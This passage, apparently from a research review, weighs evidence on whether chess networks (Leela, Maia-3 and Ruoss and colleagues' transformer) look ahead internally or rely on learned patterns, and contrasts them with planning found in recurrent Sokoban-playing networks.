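The commenter who had argued that Leela relies on multi-move patterns later tested the idea on composed chess problems, which are invented puzzles whose positions often look quite unlike those from real games. A network that depended on familiar patterns should do worse on them than one that could calculate.

He collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. After removing those with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, he kept 1,895 in which exactly one move wins. In 1,274 of these, White can force checkmate in fewer than ten moves. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895.

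His main test compared this choice with Leela's estimate of White's winning chances. If Leela chose the right move because it had found the checkmate, its estimate should have been high. The estimate averaged only about 40 per cent for the checkmate problems it solved, compared with about 30 per cent for those it failed. Among all the problems it solved, the estimate fell almost to zero when White was far behind in material, although a person who had calculated the win would have ignored the material.

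He also found that Leela solved long checkmate problems more often than short ones, whereas a player who calculates should find long ones harder. This result is less persuasive because, as he pointed out, the short problems probably have more surprising first moves.

The winning estimates are stronger evidence. If each player's moves are counted separately, a checkmate in two takes three moves, well within the range in which Cruz found look-ahead, and a checkmate in eight takes 15. If Leela looked ahead to the end of the short checkmates, it should have been more confident about them, but its estimate was about the same at every length. The estimate comes from a separate output head, which might not use all the information behind the move, but the result still suggests that Leela often finds the first move of a winning line without seeing the win.

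Jenner replied that these problems are so hard that Leela often gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural. For this reason, his team had removed puzzles that the weak network could solve. The commenter had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that he had picked positions networks are bad at.

By the end, their disagreement was fairly small. The commenter accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but thought he could rule out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of its skill. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but that "rule out" was too strong given how unusual the positions were.

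They still framed the question differently. The commenter expected a turning point in training, after which a network that had learned an algorithm could discard much of its stored knowledge. Jenner agreed that Leela probably hasn't passed such a point, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he thought of a continuous range, with Leela far from both ends. He was arguing that Leela contains a particular structure, and wasn't trying to settle whether it reasons or recognises patterns.

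The two sets of results are compatible, because Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which look-ahead was likely. But Leela's results on the composed problems suggest that it doesn't reliably follow forced wins to the end, which is a serious problem for the claim that it searches.

### What playing strength can show

Strong play alone doesn't show that a network searches internally, even though people and traditional programs calculate to play well. Ruoss and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict how Stockfish would evaluate each legal move in a position, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles in a test where fewer than 2 per cent of the starting positions appeared in its training data, so it wasn't simply recalling positions. But it could have solved them by applying learned patterns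 to new positions, without looking ahead.

The rating should be read with caution, because the same network was rated only 2299 against bots on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that bots would keep playing, that human and bot ratings may not be comparable, and that bots may punish tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, add that nobody has tested networks of this kind at the slow time controls used in classical chess.

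The program of Ruoss and colleagues plays "without search" in the sense that it doesn't play out what follows each move. It does compare all the legal moves explicitly, running the network once for each and picking the move with the highest score. When the network gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99 per cent, the researchers checked with Stockfish and, if its evaluation matched, used Stockfish to choose among them. They did this because the network sometimes switched between different ways of winning and failed to finish the game.

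Ruoss and colleagues made a more informative comparison by testing one network, T82, with and without external search. T82 is the network used in the look-ahead studies. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, but Jenner and colleagues identify it as a transformer. T82 had a tournament rating of 2292 when it chose moves from its policy output alone, and 2858 with 400 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search per move. A 566-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 96 per cent, so a single pass through T82 falls far short of replacing that search.

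Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, partly because a deeper transformer might be able to run more steps of a repeated procedure. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5 per cent with 8 layers, 81.3 per cent with 16 and 79.5 per cent with 32. If the network used each extra layer to look further ahead, 32 layers should have helped, but the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

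Skill at puzzles also doesn't guarantee strong play. Miłosz and colleagues further trained a newer Leela network to produce several versions. The version further trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost about 260 rating points in play without search. Look-ahead in puzzles may therefore be weak evidence of how a network chooses most of its moves.

### The same network at different skill levels

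Strong and weak networks are difficult to compare because they differ in many ways. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) avoids this problem by using Maia-3, which imitates human players and takes a skill rating as part of its input, so Litman could change the level of play without changing any weights. This version of Maia-3 has 23 million parameters and 8 layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads in each.

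He removed each head in turn, at 19 skill settings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the logit of a chosen move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer $\ell$, their average depth is

$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}.$$

For knight forks that attack the king and queen, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and highest settings and rose at each of the 18 steps. Forks by pawns, bishops and rooks shifted by 0.52 to 0.55 layers. These figures cover only positions in which the fork was Maia-3's top choice at every setting.

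Leela's growing confidence in the fork doesn't explain why the computation moved deeper. In the same positions, the best alternative moves and blunders became less likely as the setting rose, but the computation behind them also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper. The logit lens also showed forks reaching three-quarters of their final logit later in the network at higher settings.

One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every skill setting. For knight forks, heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential as the setting rose, and together accounted for 30 per cent of the total effect at the highest setting. The layer 5 head appears to attend from valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could attack two of them. Litman suggests that the network keeps using a simple early computation and adds more specialised ones at higher settings.

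Litman's results give little reason to equate deeper layers with longer lines of play, though he notes a parallel with human players, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise. He measured how much further the solution to a puzzle shifted than the best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the later layers were extending a line of play, the extra shift should have been larger for longer checkmates. For sacrifices, which provide the clearest evidence of look-ahead in Leela, he could not distinguish the extra shift from zero.

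A network can recognise knight forks from their geometry alone, so applying more precise patterns at higher skill settings could explain the results at least as well as looking further ahead. Litman tested only attention heads, and his full results come from one size of network, though early results from a smaller and a larger one look similar.

### Planning with time to compute

The evidence for search is stronger in recurrent networks, which keep an internal state and update it repeatedly with the same weights. The networks studied play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze to marked squares. The player can't pull the boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The networks learned through trial and error, without an explicit model of how the game works.

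Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to find concepts relevant to planning, traced how plans formed inside the network, and intervened to check that the plans affected its actions. The algorithm they found strongly resembles a parallel search that works both forwards and backwards. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation.

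*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a plan inside the network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and improved over the first few steps. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moved in circles, which gave it more time to compute before pushing a box. Extra computation helps even without this circling. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that showing the network the first position ten times before it moves improves its solve rate by 4.7 per cent.

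The same study partly explains how the plan develops. Some channels in the network's state each represent a direction, and high activation at a location means the network will push a box from there in that direction. Fixed weights extend the plan from one location to the next. When the plan meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can take over. The conference version by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) describes this as a form of backtracking.

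Planning is easier in Sokoban in one respect, because the network has no opponent's replies to consider. The Sokoban network is also recurrent, so it can apply the same weights at every step, whereas Leela would need separate copies in different layers to repeat an operation within one pass. Researchers can't give Leela more time on a position to see whether its plan improves, because it processes each position only once. They also haven't found a component in Leela that computes the next move in a line from the current one, as the weights that extend the plan do in the Sokoban network.
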